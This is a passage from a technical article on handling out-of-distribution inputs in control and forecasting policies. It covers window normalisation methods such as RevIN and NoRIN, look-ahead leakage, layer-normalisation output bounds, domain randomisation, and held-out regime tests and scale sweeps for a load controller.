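| Exchange rates | 1.425 | 0.569 | 0.461 |
| Power equipment (ETTm2) | 1.501 | 0.461 | 0.306 |
| Electricity | 0.277 | 0.197 | 0.193 |
| Traffic | 0.665 | 0.641 | 0.628 |

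Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement, and restoring the statistics adds a substantial gain on the first two datasets. The study also found, four years before the ablation by Berthelier and colleagues, that RevIN performed equally well with and without its learned constants.

An engineer can apply the same idea to a policy by giving it the window's mean and standard deviation as extra inputs. These inputs can also fall outside the training range, so a ratio such as mean load to capacity is safer than the raw mean. The electricity-trading experiments by Klicks and colleagues also support keeping the level.

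### Statistics for a future that differs from the window

RevIN restores the mean and spread of the past window, even if the load is rising and the forecast period will have a higher mean. *FreqLite* (2026) describes how this error grows along the forecast, because the old statistics become less accurate with each step. It therefore adjusts them for how far ahead each step is. A learned gate determines how much the forecast relies on the window's statistics and how much it relies on a level set by the model.

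Dish-TS, an earlier method, learns one pair of level and scale values for normalising the input and another for restoring the output. SAN divides the window into slices, normalises each slice separately and predicts the statistics of future slices. If the load rose from 100 to 120 to 140 over three slices, SAN could learn to predict about 160 for the next slice, whereas RevIN would restore the window's average of 120.

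*Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) proposes a softened form of RevIN because changes in the local mean or variance may themselves help predict the future.

In *NoRIN*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) compared several of these methods on six forecasting models, five datasets and three forecast lengths, with three random seeds each. They also tested their own non-linear method, NoRIN. The table gives some of the squared errors for forecasts 720 steps ahead.

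| Model and data | None | RevIN | SAN | Dish-TS | NoRIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchTST, exchange rates | 1.77 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 5.09 | 0.94 |
| PatchTST, power equipment (ETTh2) | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 4.22 | 0.45 |
| DLinear, exchange rates | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| DLinear, power equipment (ETTh2) | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

SAN performed much like RevIN. Dish-TS performed reasonably with the linear model but was very unstable with PatchTST, where the standard deviation between seeds exceeded the average error. Predicting how the statistics will change is itself a forecasting problem, and a bad prediction can cause more error than RevIN's assumption that they stay the same. A policy that outputs actions has no forecast to denormalise, so only the input normalisation from these methods applies to it.

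### Outliers and non-linear normalisation

A single extreme reading can distort a window's mean and standard deviation. In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the readings from their median. They multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed data.

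On electricity data with DLinear, the squared error for forecasts 96 steps ahead was 13.3 without window normalisation, 104.0 with RevIN and 12.9 with the robust statistics. The average absolute error only about doubled under RevIN, from 0.40 to 0.78, so a small number of very large errors probably account for most of the increase in squared error.

This seems to contradict Berthelier and colleagues, who found that RevIN greatly improved electricity forecasts, including those of DLinear. Data cleaning may explain the difference, since Berthelier and colleagues removed constant windows and several users with many missing values. Fu and Yang attribute the failure to extreme outliers, because the standard deviation averaged more than 100 million times the MAD. But a ratio that large also arises when more than half the readings in a window are identical, because the MAD is then zero apart from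 any small constant added to avoid dividing by zero.

Robust statistics also respond more slowly to a real change. Ten readings into the load controller's new regime, a load of 200 becomes 1.9 when normalised by the mean and standard deviation of a 50-reading window. With the median and scaled MAD, it is still about 6.7, because most of the readings in the window are from before the change. The jump stays visible for longer, but the policy also has to extrapolate for longer. When a spike arrives, it is often impossible to tell whether it is a faulty reading or the start of a new regime.

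Fu and Yang tried to choose the method automatically, with a program that used RevIN for datasets with frequent structural changes and a robust method for the others. The program chose RevIN for the electricity data, where RevIN failed worst, and overall it did worse than using the median and MAD everywhere.

NoRIN, Zhang and Xiao's method, also starts from the median and MAD but then compresses extreme values:

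z = ε + δ · arcsinh((x − median) / MAD)

The constant δ controls how strongly the function compresses the tails, and ε corrects for skew. With δ = 1 and ε = 0, a load of 120 in the old regime becomes 1.8, and a first reading of 200 becomes 3.4. When Zhang and Xiao learned δ and ε together with the network's weights, training pushed both constants back towards ordinary linear scaling, so they chose the constants in a separate search on validation data and kept them fixed while training the network.

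NoRIN had a lower error than RevIN in 83 of 90 comparisons, and its error was 0.056 lower on average across all 90. About a quarter of that average comes from one comparison, in which NoRIN's error was 1.00 and RevIN's was 2.27 (with a standard deviation of 1.93 between seeds). NoRIN also had at least 60 rounds of tuning for each comparison, which may account for part of its lead. These results support a small, fairly consistent gain better than they support a large one.

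### Updating statistics in front of a frozen policy

*DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026) reports a rare test with policies that act. Teams of four simulated robots delivered packages in a warehouse, searched for disaster victims or mapped an area. Alqithami trained one policy per task with full sensors, froze it, and tested it on robots with the original sensors and with three increasingly severe sets of changes. In the most severe set, three of the four robots had only one kind of sensor.

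One version added running statistics, which kept updating during the test and restarted for each run. Like the statistics of a recent window, they adapt to new inputs without changing the policy's weights. The table shows the average reward per episode over five seeds.

| Task | Original sensors: frozen policy | Original sensors: with updating | Severe changes: frozen policy | Severe changes: with updating |
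| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 254.7 | 269.5 | 251.6 | 268.9 |
| Search and rescue | 16.0 | 17.7 | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| Mapping | 4,771 | 4,715 | 4,784 | 4,695 |

Updating the statistics helped in the warehouse, harmed mapping and had mixed effects in search and rescue. The warehouse gain was almost as large with the original sensors, where there was no mismatch to correct, which weakens Alqithami's interpretation of the gain as a partial correction for mismatched sensors. The frozen policy also lost little when the sensors changed, and in mapping its reward rose slightly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether updated statistics can restore a policy's performance on inputs far outside its training range.

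More likely, the new scaling changed the policy's behaviour in a way that happened to suit one task. The frozen policy normally takes raw observations as input, so normalising them with running statistics changes their scale even when the sensors are unchanged. For example, a missing distance sensor reports a constant 1, its maximum range. Subtracting the running mean turns this into 0, which on the original scale means an obstacle right next to the robot.

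The warehouse gain was also less useful than the reward suggests. Under severe changes, updating raised average deliveries from 0.142 to 0.158 per episode. At 100 points per delivery, this accounts for less than 2 of the 17 extra points. The rest must come from other parts of the reward, such as staying closer to packages and drop-off zones or colliding less often.

In mapping, the reward fell by only 2 per cent under severe changes, but the share of episodes in which the robots covered at least three-quarters of the area fell from 4.0 per cent to zero. Five more seeds gave the same result. The inputs include absolute position, which probably matters for covering an area, so losing its level could have contributed.

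Alqithami's own method, DC-Ada, adapts the inputs according to reward instead of statistics. It tries small random changes to a transformation of each robot's observations and keeps those that raise the team's reward in short trials. In the same mapping test, it reached the coverage target in 12.4 per cent of episodes, although its average reward was slightly below the frozen policy's. It needs a reward signal during use and a setting where trials that may go badly are acceptable.

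### Actions that move the statistics

A policy's actions affect its later inputs. If those inputs are normalised by their recent statistics, a persistent error can gradually shift the statistics until the affected inputs normalise to typical values.

The earlier system with x′ = 1.1x + a makes this easy to calculate. The correct rule, a = −0.6x, halves the deviation x at every step. Now suppose the program subtracts the mean m of the last 50 states, including the current one, before the policy reads the state. The same rule becomes a = −0.6(x − m), and the system follows

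x′ = 0.5x + 0.6m

If the state has stayed at 10 for 50 steps, m is also 10. The policy receives zero and does nothing, so the state rises to 11. In the long run, the deviation grows by about 0.7 per cent per step and doubles roughly every 100 steps.

This failure is easy to miss in a short test. Starting from a window of zeros, a sudden deviation of 10 falls to about 0.6 within ten steps, which looks like a recovery, but the correct rule would have reduced it to 0.01. The remaining deviation then enters the mean and starts to grow. The congestion controllers in the study by Mazilu and colleagues failed because their reference delay stayed the same when conditions changed. Here the reference moves too easily, shifting to include the error that the policy should correct.

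Window normalisation is safest for inputs that the policy can't influence. The load controller can normalise the load by a recent window if capacity is also an input. The controller's actions affect the queue, so the queue length should keep a fixed reference, such as the longest acceptable queue. A longer window only slows the problem down, and the deviation in the example still grows with 500 readings instead of 50.

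### Statistics that include future data

During development, an engineer usually has the whole log and can easily compute statistics from readings that the policy would not yet have when deployed. This is called look-ahead leakage, and it can make a useless policy look excellent in a test.

Suppose a program normalises each day's loads by that day's mean and standard deviation. On a normal day, the mean is 100, so a morning load of 100 becomes 0. On another day, the load jumps from around 100 to around 200 at noon. The mean for the whole day is then 150 and the standard deviation is 52, so the same morning load becomes about −0.95. A policy can learn that morning values near −0.95 precede a jump, and add servers hours before it happens. In use, the afternoon's readings don't exist yet, so the policy can't predict the jump this way.

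Trading policies are especially easy to overrate in this way. If a program scales prices by the lowest and highest price of the year, an input of 0 is the year's low and an input of 1 is its high. A policy that buys at 0 and sells at 1 will do very well in the test, but nobody knows either price until the year is over. A centred window, which averages readings before and after each moment, also leaks future data, but over a shorter period.

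RevIN avoids this problem because it computes its statistics only from the window the model has already received. Berthelier and colleagues use the past window's statistics even to scale the true future values in the normalised loss. A policy's program should likewise use only readings that have arrived by the time it acts, including the current one.

An engineer can check for leakage by choosing a moment in the log and computing the policy's inputs twice, once from the full log and once from a copy that ends at that moment. If the inputs differ, the program uses future data. The check should cover many moments, especially those just before large jumps, where leakage changes the inputs most.

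## Normalisation inside the network and wider training ranges

Some inputs, such as the load controller's queue length, have to keep a fixed scale, so a queue longer than any in training gives the policy a larger number than it has seen before. Engineers can limit the effect of such a number by normalising inside the network. They can also train the policy under a wider range of conditions, so that fewer inputs are unfamiliar.

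### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation standardises the activations of one layer, separately for each input. If the layer has m units with activations h₁ to h_m, it computes

ĥ_j = (h_j − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those m activations. Many versions then multiply each result by a learned constant and add another. Unlike batch normalisation, the calculation uses no other inputs, so it is the same in training and in use.

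If a layer's activations are 0, 6, 6 and 8, their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 3, so normalisation changes them to −1.67, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. If all four activations are ten times larger, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 30, so the normalised values are the same.

Multiplying the input by ten doesn't quite multiply every activation by ten, because each unit also adds a constant. But the constants matter less as the input grows. The table shows a layer of three units that computes z, 1 and −z from the standardised load z.

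| Load | z | Activations | After layer normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | −0.71, 1.41, −0.71 |
| 120 | 2 | 2, 1, −2 | 0.98, 0.39, −1.37 |
| 200 | 10 | 10, 1, −10 | 1.18, 0.08, −1.26 |
| 300 | 20 | 20, 1, −20 | 1.20, 0.04, −1.24 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 90, 1, −90 | 1.22, 0.01, −1.23 |

The first value rises by 1.69 between loads of 100 and 120 but by only 0.04 between 200 and 1,000, so the later layers receive nearly the same input for all loads in the higher range.

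A very large input also weakens the effect of the other features. Suppose a higher failure rate adds 1 to the second unit's activation. At a load of 120, this raises the normalised value by 0.31, but at a load of 1,000 it raises it by only 0.009. The controller therefore barely responds to failures when the load is highest.

### What the theorem guarantees

The squares of the m normalised activations average 1, so their vector always has length √m. If the output is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant term, its size can't exceed √m times the length of the weight vector, plus the absolute value of the constant term. Once trained, a network of this kind therefore has a fixed limit on the size of its output, determined by its weights.

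A low training loss doesn't ensure a low bound on the network's outputs. Suppose two normalised activations are equal on every training input but differ elsewhere. Weights of 1,000,000 and −1,000,000 on these activations cancel on the training data, leaving the loss unchanged, but produce enormous outputs on other inputs. Ziomek and colleagues prove more generally that some weights that minimise the training loss can give arbitrarily large outputs despite layer normalisation. A useful guarantee must therefore account for which weights training finds.

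Their main theorem does this with the neural tangent kernel, the idealisation that Xu and colleagues used to study linear extrapolation. The kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the prediction at x. The theorem assumes that:

- the network is fully connected and infinitely wide, and gradient descent with small steps trains it to convergence on squared error
- the activation function φ acts on each unit separately, is differentiable almost everywhere and satisfies φ(cx) = c^k · φ(x) for every c > 0 and some fixed k > 0.5 (for ReLU, k = 1)
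- the matrix of kernel values between training inputs has a smallest eigenvalue λ above zero, which rules out duplicate inputs, for example

Without layer normalisation, training on some finite datasets produces predictions whose average over the random initial weights grows without limit. The proof uses training inputs that all lie within 90 degrees of one another as seen from the origin. Raw readings that are always positive, such as loads, meet that condition.

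With at least one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, Θ(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. For n training examples with targets no larger than Y, it follows that

|E f(x)| ≤ Y · √(Cn / λ)

for every input x, however distant. (The paper's own formula has Y inside the square root. That can't be right in general, because doubling every target doubles the expected prediction.) An appendix extends the result to almost all popular activation functions.

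The bound can be very loose. With C = 1, 10,000 examples and λ = 0.01, it allows outputs 1,000 times larger than any target. Successive readings in a control log are often nearly identical, which makes λ small. An engineer who only needs to limit the action can get a much tighter bound by clipping it or passing it through a tanh.

### Better predictions outside the range

Ziomek and colleagues also tested finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. They used toy data from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, with five random seeds each. Beyond the data, the network without layer normalisation continued the trend from the edge, while networks with it soon levelled off, wherever in the network the normalisation was placed. Levelling off gives wrong predictions for the straight line if the line continues.

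In a more realistic test, the networks predicted a structural measure of proteins from nine physical and chemical features. The full dataset has 45,730 examples. The training data contained only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and the out-of-range test used the larger ones. The table gives R² averaged over ten seeds. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the test set's mean.

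| Model | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The plain network made more extreme predictions for large proteins. Errors grew with protein size for every network, but fastest without layer normalisation. XGBoost did worst, even though decision trees can't extrapolate in a straight line either, so bounded predictions alone don't explain the improvement from layer normalisation.

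In the last test, networks estimated age from photographs of faces. The training images came from four ethnic groups, and the out-of-range images came from people outside those groups. With layer normalisation before the first hidden layer only, R² was 0.68 on the training groups and 0.47 on the others, averaged over 250 seeds. With normalisation before every hidden layer, it was 0.66 and 0.42. Normalising before only the second layer helped less but clearly beat the network without normalisation. This test changes the kind of face rather than the size of the inputs, so it gives little evidence about how a policy would handle a doubled load.

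These models make predictions but don't control a system. In the earlier system x′ = 1.1x + a, a policy whose action levelled off at 1.2 couldn't recover from a state above 12, whereas many policies whose action continued in a straight line recovered from every starting state. Stable predictions can therefore make a controlled system unstable. Ziomek and colleagues also caution that a bounded extrapolation may be wrong.

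### Keeping the size of an input

Some networks normalise the input vector by dividing it by its length. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this turns both (1, 0) and (2, 0) into (1, 0). Their network, SimbaV2, standardises the observation with running statistics, then appends a constant, 3 by default, before dividing by the length. With the 3 appended, the two vectors become (0.32, 0, 0.95) and (0.55, 0, 0.83), so they remain distinct.

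Over 57 simulated control tasks, the average score was 0.892 with the constant, 0.810 without it, and 0.809 when the network skipped this normalisation of the input. The two lower-scoring versions used only three seeds, and their uncertainty intervals overlap slightly with that of the full method. All the tests took place in the training environments. The constant helps little for very large inputs. For example, 10 and 90 in the first position become 0.96 and 0.999.

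### Value networks and unfamiliar actions

In actor-critic algorithms, layer normalisation often serves a different purpose, which is to help keep the critic from overrating untried actions. If the critic's estimates are rising at the edge of the data, a ReLU critic continues the rise beyond it and overrates the actions there. The actor then learns to favour those actions. When training uses only a fixed dataset, no new experience corrects the mistake.

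*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) uses layer normalisation in the critic to keep such estimates from growing without limit. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that this works because the size of the weights limits the estimate, as described above, even for actions outside the data.

However, a ceiling doesn't make the critic rank actions correctly. If familiar actions are worth at most 5 and the ceiling is 8, the critic can still value an untried action at 7. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measures how far the critic's highest-valued actions lie from the data. In one dataset for a hopping robot, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62, where 1 is the largest possible. The highest-valued actions averaged 0.95 without layer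 normalisation and 0.94 with it. In three other datasets, the recorded actions averaged 0.81 to 0.84, and the highest-valued actions averaged 0.98 or 0.99 with or without layer normalisation.

The paper's method trains the critic to assign the lowest possible value to physically impossible actions, typically 100 to 1,000 times beyond the real limits. This encourages the critic's value estimates to decrease for actions outside the data. The method also multiplies the rewards by a large factor, which, together with layer normalisation, makes the critic treat familiar and unfamiliar actions less similarly.

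Layer normalisation can prevent divergence and still reduce performance. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained a simulated two-legged walker with unusually wide critics and four updates per step of experience. They ran each of 32 seeds with and without layer normalisation in the critic. Estimates or losses exploded in 17 of the runs without it and in none of the runs with it. In the 15 pairs where neither run exploded, however, the median return was 84.8 with layer normalisation and 251.7 without. The runs lasted only 80,000 steps, so the normalised critic may have learned more slowly. Bu and colleagues also found no explosions in 24 short runs with networks and batches of standard size, so the protection matters mainly for large critics.

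### Policies that return to a default

A policy can also have a default behaviour for unfamiliar inputs. In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) start from a cloned policy and improve it by reinforcement learning. They want the policy to explore at random where the demonstrations give no guidance, whereas an ordinary network may confidently choose a bad action there.

Their policy draws a number from a normal distribution and passes it through a tanh to get the action. The mean and variance of that distribution are

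mean = μᵀφ(s)  and  variance = φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s)

where φ(s) contains the last-layer features for state s, and μ and Σ are learned. The features are stationary, which means that the inner product of φ(s) and φ(s′) depends only on the distance between the two inputs. To approximate this, the network multiplies its inner activations by fixed random weights and applies periodic functions such as sine and cosine.

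Because sin² + cos² = 1, the feature vector has the same length for every input. When an input is far from the training data, its feature vector is nearly perpendicular to those from training, so what the network learned in training has little effect. The mean returns to about zero and the variance to its large initial value.

Palenicek and colleagues compared stationary features with a standard network on 11 simulated manipulation tasks, using ten seeds for each. The stationary features clearly improved further training on six tasks, but the researchers did not test a frozen policy on shifted inputs. Whether a policy falls back to its default in an unfamiliar state also depends on the inner layers. If they map that state to familiar activations, the policy acts as confidently as it did in training.

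Random exploration is useful in a simulator but rarely in a running service. If an action of zero means no change in capacity, a load controller that used only the mean action would leave capacity unchanged during an unfamiliar overload.

### Training on a wider range

Layer normalisation and stationary features affect what a policy does outside its training range, but neither can provide the right action there. The policy can learn the right action from training data that covers the new conditions. If some training episodes have loads near 200, the training objective depends on the policy's actions at those loads, and the network interpolates between examples instead of extrapolating from loads near 100.

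Domain randomisation creates such data in a simulator. As *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes, the program draws new parameters at the start of each episode, such as mass, friction or sensor noise, and then trains the policy as usual. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the objective as the average return over these systems:

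J(π) = E_ξ [return of policy π in a system with parameters ξ]

For the load controller, an engineer could vary the number of users and servers independently. Training would then include a load of 200 both with enough servers and with too few. If capacity is one of its inputs, the policy can learn a different action for each case, which rescaling the load alone would not allow.

*Physical AI* (2026) warns that a training range containing the true value is of little use if the program almost never draws values near it. If the average load is drawn uniformly between 0 and 10,000, only 1 per cent of episodes have an average between 150 and 250. If it is drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 10,000, about 7 per cent do.

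*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the real system as accurately as practical and randomising only over the uncertainty that remains. It also warns against implausible combinations of parameters, which can teach the policy to ignore differences that matter. Automatic domain randomisation, described in *Physical AI*, starts with narrow ranges and widens each one when the policy performs well enough within it.

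Cloned policies are harder to prepare this way, because new conditions need new demonstrations. *Physical AI* cites a study in which adding simulated data to real demonstrations improved performance on real robots by 38 per cent on average.

A policy trained without variation can perform well in simulation but fail on a physical robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, a 2026 study of a self-balancing bicycle, such a policy survived 95 per cent of simulated runs at one difficulty level, while two policies trained with randomisation survived 91 and 94 per cent. On the physical robot, the policy trained without variation vibrated strongly and fell at once.

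### Why a wide range makes a policy cautious

A small example shows where the caution comes from. Let x be a deviation from the target and b the strength of a motor:

x′ = x + ba

With the rule a = −kx, the deviation becomes (1 − bk)x at each step. If the engineer knows that b = 1, setting k = 1 removes the whole deviation in one step.

Now suppose b could be anywhere between 0.2 and 3. With k = 1, the strongest motor turns x into −2x, so the deviation doubles in size at every step. Setting k = 0.625 gives the best worst case, in which each step reduces the deviation to 0.875 of its previous size for both the weakest and the strongest motor. With an ordinary motor (b = 1), the factor is 0.375, so removing 99 per cent of the deviation takes five steps instead of the one step needed with k = 1. A policy with a memory can do better, because it can estimate b from how the system responds.

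The measured loss in performance from randomisation can be small when the range is narrow. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balances a pendulum, and the program varies mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10 per cent. During training, the policy with randomisation scored 398 and the one without it 428. That difference is well within the spread between episodes, and the two policies trained under different conditions. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the policy trained with randomisation averaged 643 and the other 440.

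### How wide the range should be

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks with five widths of training range. Each range sets the multipliers applied to the normal values of mass, damping, motor strength, friction and length. The table shows two of these parameters.

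| Training range | Mass | Damping | Position of the shifted tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 1 | 1 | Outside |
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.7–1.5 | Outside |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.6–1.7 | Partly inside |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.5–2.0 | Inside |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.3–3.0 | Inside |

One set of 15 test systems stayed within the narrow range. The other set was shifted, with masses of 0.70 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.30 times normal and similar changes to the other parameters.

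On tests near normal conditions, narrow randomisation often beat training without variation, but wider ranges could reduce the gain. The broad and extensive ranges covered every test system, but they did not consistently beat the narrow and moderate ranges on the shifted tests. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, policies trained on the narrow range did well on the shifted tests, even though all of those tests lay outside that range.

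Training on a range that includes the new conditions therefore removes the need to extrapolate but doesn't ensure good performance. Hamed and colleagues suggest that wider ranges make the task harder to learn and leave less experience for each part of the range. The shifted tests were also fairly close to the narrow range, so the results don't show that a policy trained on that range would still work if the mass doubled. For each setting, the researchers tested only the best of several training runs, so readers can't tell from these tests how often training went wrong.

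Performance can fall even when conditions are only slightly outside the training ranges. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) used domain randomisation to train a humanoid robot to walk. Under the training conditions, 94.1 per cent of 2,048 simulated robots completed a 20-second walk. When the researchers widened the ranges by 10 per cent and also changed the ground friction, the share fell to 89.5 per cent.

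Changes to properties that the simulator had never varied did far more damage. When Cha and colleagues added springiness to the joints, two of three policies trained with randomisation fell and the third did not move forward. On soft, uneven ground with altered feet, all three fell within six seconds.

Their own method varies the forces instead of a list of parameters. In half of the parallel simulations, a small neural network with random weights adds a torque of up to 50 newton-metres to each joint, depending on the robot's state. The program draws new weights for every episode and never trains them. Policies trained this way completed 99.7 per cent of the walks under the original conditions and 98.4 per cent under the wider ones. With springy joints, the robot still walked, but at 0.36 metres per second instead of the commanded 0.8.

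## Testing for range failures and monitoring a deployed policy

Cha and colleagues did not discover how fragile the randomised walking policies were until they changed a property that the simulator had always held constant. Engineers can look for such failures before release by testing a policy on periods and input scales excluded from training. No test covers every possible change, so the running policy also needs alarms and a fallback.

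### Holding out periods and regimes

The test before release splits the data by time, as the audit before training does, but it scores the finished policy. The engineer trains on the earlier part and tests on a later period that did not influence the weights, the normalisation statistics or the choice of settings. If the policy's inputs use the last 50 readings, a gap of 50 readings between the two parts keeps training data out of the first test windows. If the policy's actions affect its inputs, the test needs a simulator, because a log records only what followed the actions someone took.

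A later period can happen to be easy, like the calm validation years in the electricity-trading study by Klicks and colleagues, so holding out whole regimes is also useful. Suppose the load log contains ordinary weeks, a holiday peak and a month after a large customer joined. The engineer can train three policies, each without one of these regimes, and test each on the regime left out of its training. The worst of the three scores is a safer guide to the next unfamiliar regime than the average, though a policy could do even worse on a regime unlike all three.

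### Sweeping one scale at a time

In a scale sweep, the engineer multiplies one input by a series of factors and leaves the others alone. Multiplying only the reading imitates a sensor fault. The service and the right actions stay the same, so any drop in performance is the policy's error. Multiplying the real demand may also make the task harder.

Comparing the policy with a simple controller helps to show whether performance fell because the task got harder or because the policy handles it poorly. For the load controller, the simple controller could be a rule that keeps capacity at 1.25 times the load. If demand doubles and both perform worse by about the same amount, the task has probably become harder, but if only the policy performs worse, the problem is in the policy.

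The engineer should plot the return and the variety of the actions against distance from the training range. For continuous actions, a useful measure of variety is the share of actions at a limit. Suppose the load controller adds 10 per cent to its standard fleet for each unit of z, up to a limit of 30 per cent either way. With the original readings, 0.3 per cent of its actions are at a limit. This share rises to 3 per cent when the readings are multiplied by 1.1, 20 per cent at 1.2, 50 per cent at 1.3 and 91 per cent at 1.5. A sweep that jumped from 1 to 2 would show that the policy works at 1 and is useless at 2, but not where it begins to fail.

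### Changes before and during an episode

A policy may handle a new condition that is present from the start of an episode but fail when the same condition arises partway through. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of simulated robot tasks with 22 shifts that are set before an episode and 20 that occur during it. In tests of 17 policies on eight tasks, the shifts set beforehand cut the policies' average success rate by 25 to 42 percentage points, and those during an episode cut it by 17 to 33.

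The effect of a shift depended heavily on whether it was present from the start of an episode or introduced during it. LingBot-VA, one of the policies, succeeded in 56.7 per cent of trials when the target was already in a different location at the start, but in only 29.2 per cent when the target moved during the episode. Camera changes showed the opposite pattern. The policy succeeded in 6.3 per cent of trials when the change was fixed and 60.8 per cent when it happened during the episode, possibly because the policy had already done part of the task with the familiar view.

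For a load controller with window normalisation, a test that runs entirely at a load of 200 shows only how the policy behaves once the window has adapted. The engineer also has to make the load jump during a test, because the inputs are least familiar just after the jump.

A policy that succeeds under each of two shifts separately may still fail when they are combined. In one combination, five policies scored between 70 and 99 per cent on each shift alone, but between 9 and 13 per cent on the two together. π0.5 scored 70.0 and 92.5 per cent on the separate shifts. If the failures were independent, it would have scored about 65 per cent on the combination, but it scored 12.5. This drop may overstate the policies' weakness, because all five ended near one success in eight, which could mean that the combination made most of the eight tasks infeasible.

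### Measuring recovery

Some policies keep learning after release, so their performance may drop and then recover. Wibowo and colleagues summarise this in a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1. They first rescale performance so that 0 is the worst possible value and 1 the best. They then record its average before the shift, Z_pre, and its average, lowest and final values in a window after it, Z_post, Z_min and Z_end. With g = 1 − Z_post, the score is

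Z_adj = Z_post + g / (1 + g) · (Z_pre − Z_post)

SAS = √(Z_adj · Z_end) / (1 + (T / H) · (1 − Z_end + Z_min) · (1 − Z_end))

T is the time from the shift until performance recovers from its lowest point to a chosen target. T is zero if no recovery was needed. If performance never reaches the target, T equals H, the length of the window after the shift.

Suppose two policies both average 0.9 before a shift and 0.6 after it, and neither gets back to the target of 0.9. The first falls to 0.3, then climbs to 0.8, and scores 0.67. The second drops to 0.6, stays there, and scores 0.46.

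Wibowo and colleagues applied the score to their grid-world experiment, in which one component changed after 250 of 400 episodes and learning continued. The table gives averages over five runs for DQN, PPO and A2C, another standard algorithm.

| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation: view displaced by one cell | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Dynamics: obstacles start to move | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
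| Initial state: new starting side | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Implementation: less precise outputs | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Reward: new values | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

An engineer who tested only the displaced view would choose PPO, even though it did worst when the obstacles moved. A shift in one component tests only part of what a policy has learned, so a good score is weak evidence that the policy will handle shifts in other components. Even two changes to the same component can have different effects. PPO adapted fairly well to the displaced view but did badly under observation noise on the simulated running robot, although the robot experiment allowed no further learning.

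Many differences in the table are small compared with the spread between runs. PPO was also still improving when the shift came, with a success rate of 0.73 against 0.96 for DQN, so its score partly reflects ordinary learning. Wibowo and colleagues therefore compare each result to a run with no shift.

For a frozen policy, the immediate change in performance is more relevant, and Wibowo and colleagues report it separately. It is almost uninformative in this experiment because they measured success as an average over the last 50 episodes, and one new episode could change that average by at most 0.02.

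### Diagnosing a failing policy

Suppose the load has moved to a mean of 200 and the controller now adds the maximum 30 per cent at almost every reading. Three checks, in order of cost, narrow down the cause:

1. Check the units and the stored statistics. Compare a few raw readings with an independent source, such as the servers' own logs, and confirm that the program loaded the mean and standard deviation saved with the weights. A wrong unit or file can produce the same symptoms as a real shift.
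2. Look for extreme z-scores and saturated actions. Count how often each feature's z-score exceeds 3 in size, how often the action is at a limit, and whether the two coincide.
3. Map the shifted inputs back to the training mean and spread, and run the policy on them in simulation.

If the second check finds ordinary z-scores and varied actions, input scale is probably not the cause. For example, a software update may have slowed every server, so that familiar loads now need more capacity. The inputs may also be familiar individually but not in combination.

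The third check rescales a reading x from a regime with mean μ′ and standard deviation σ′ to μ + σ(x − μ′)/σ′, so a load of 220 becomes 110. The table shows the resulting percentage changes to the standard fleet for the controller from the scale sweep.

| Load | z-score | Policy's action | Action after mapping back | Right action if the fleet has doubled | Right action if it has not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
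| 180 | 8 | +30 | −10 | −10 | +80 |
| 200 | 10 | +30 | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| 220 | 12 | +30 | +10 | +10 | +120 |

If the standard fleet has doubled along with the load, mapping the inputs back to the training range restores the right action in every row. In that case the problem was scale, and new normalisation statistics or a ratio of load to capacity will fix it.

If the fleet has not doubled, the policy still fails, because the mapped input no longer shows the overload. The engineer should add the ratio of load to capacity as an input and retrain the policy on ratios that include the overload. If the retrained policy also fails, the right action for a given input has probably changed, and the policy needs examples from the new conditions.

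The engineer should run the third check in a simulator because, on a real overloaded service, the mapped controller would remove a tenth of the standard fleet at a load of 180. The engineer should map one feature at a time and avoid mapping any that the policy's own failure may have shifted, such as the queue length.

### Alarms on single features

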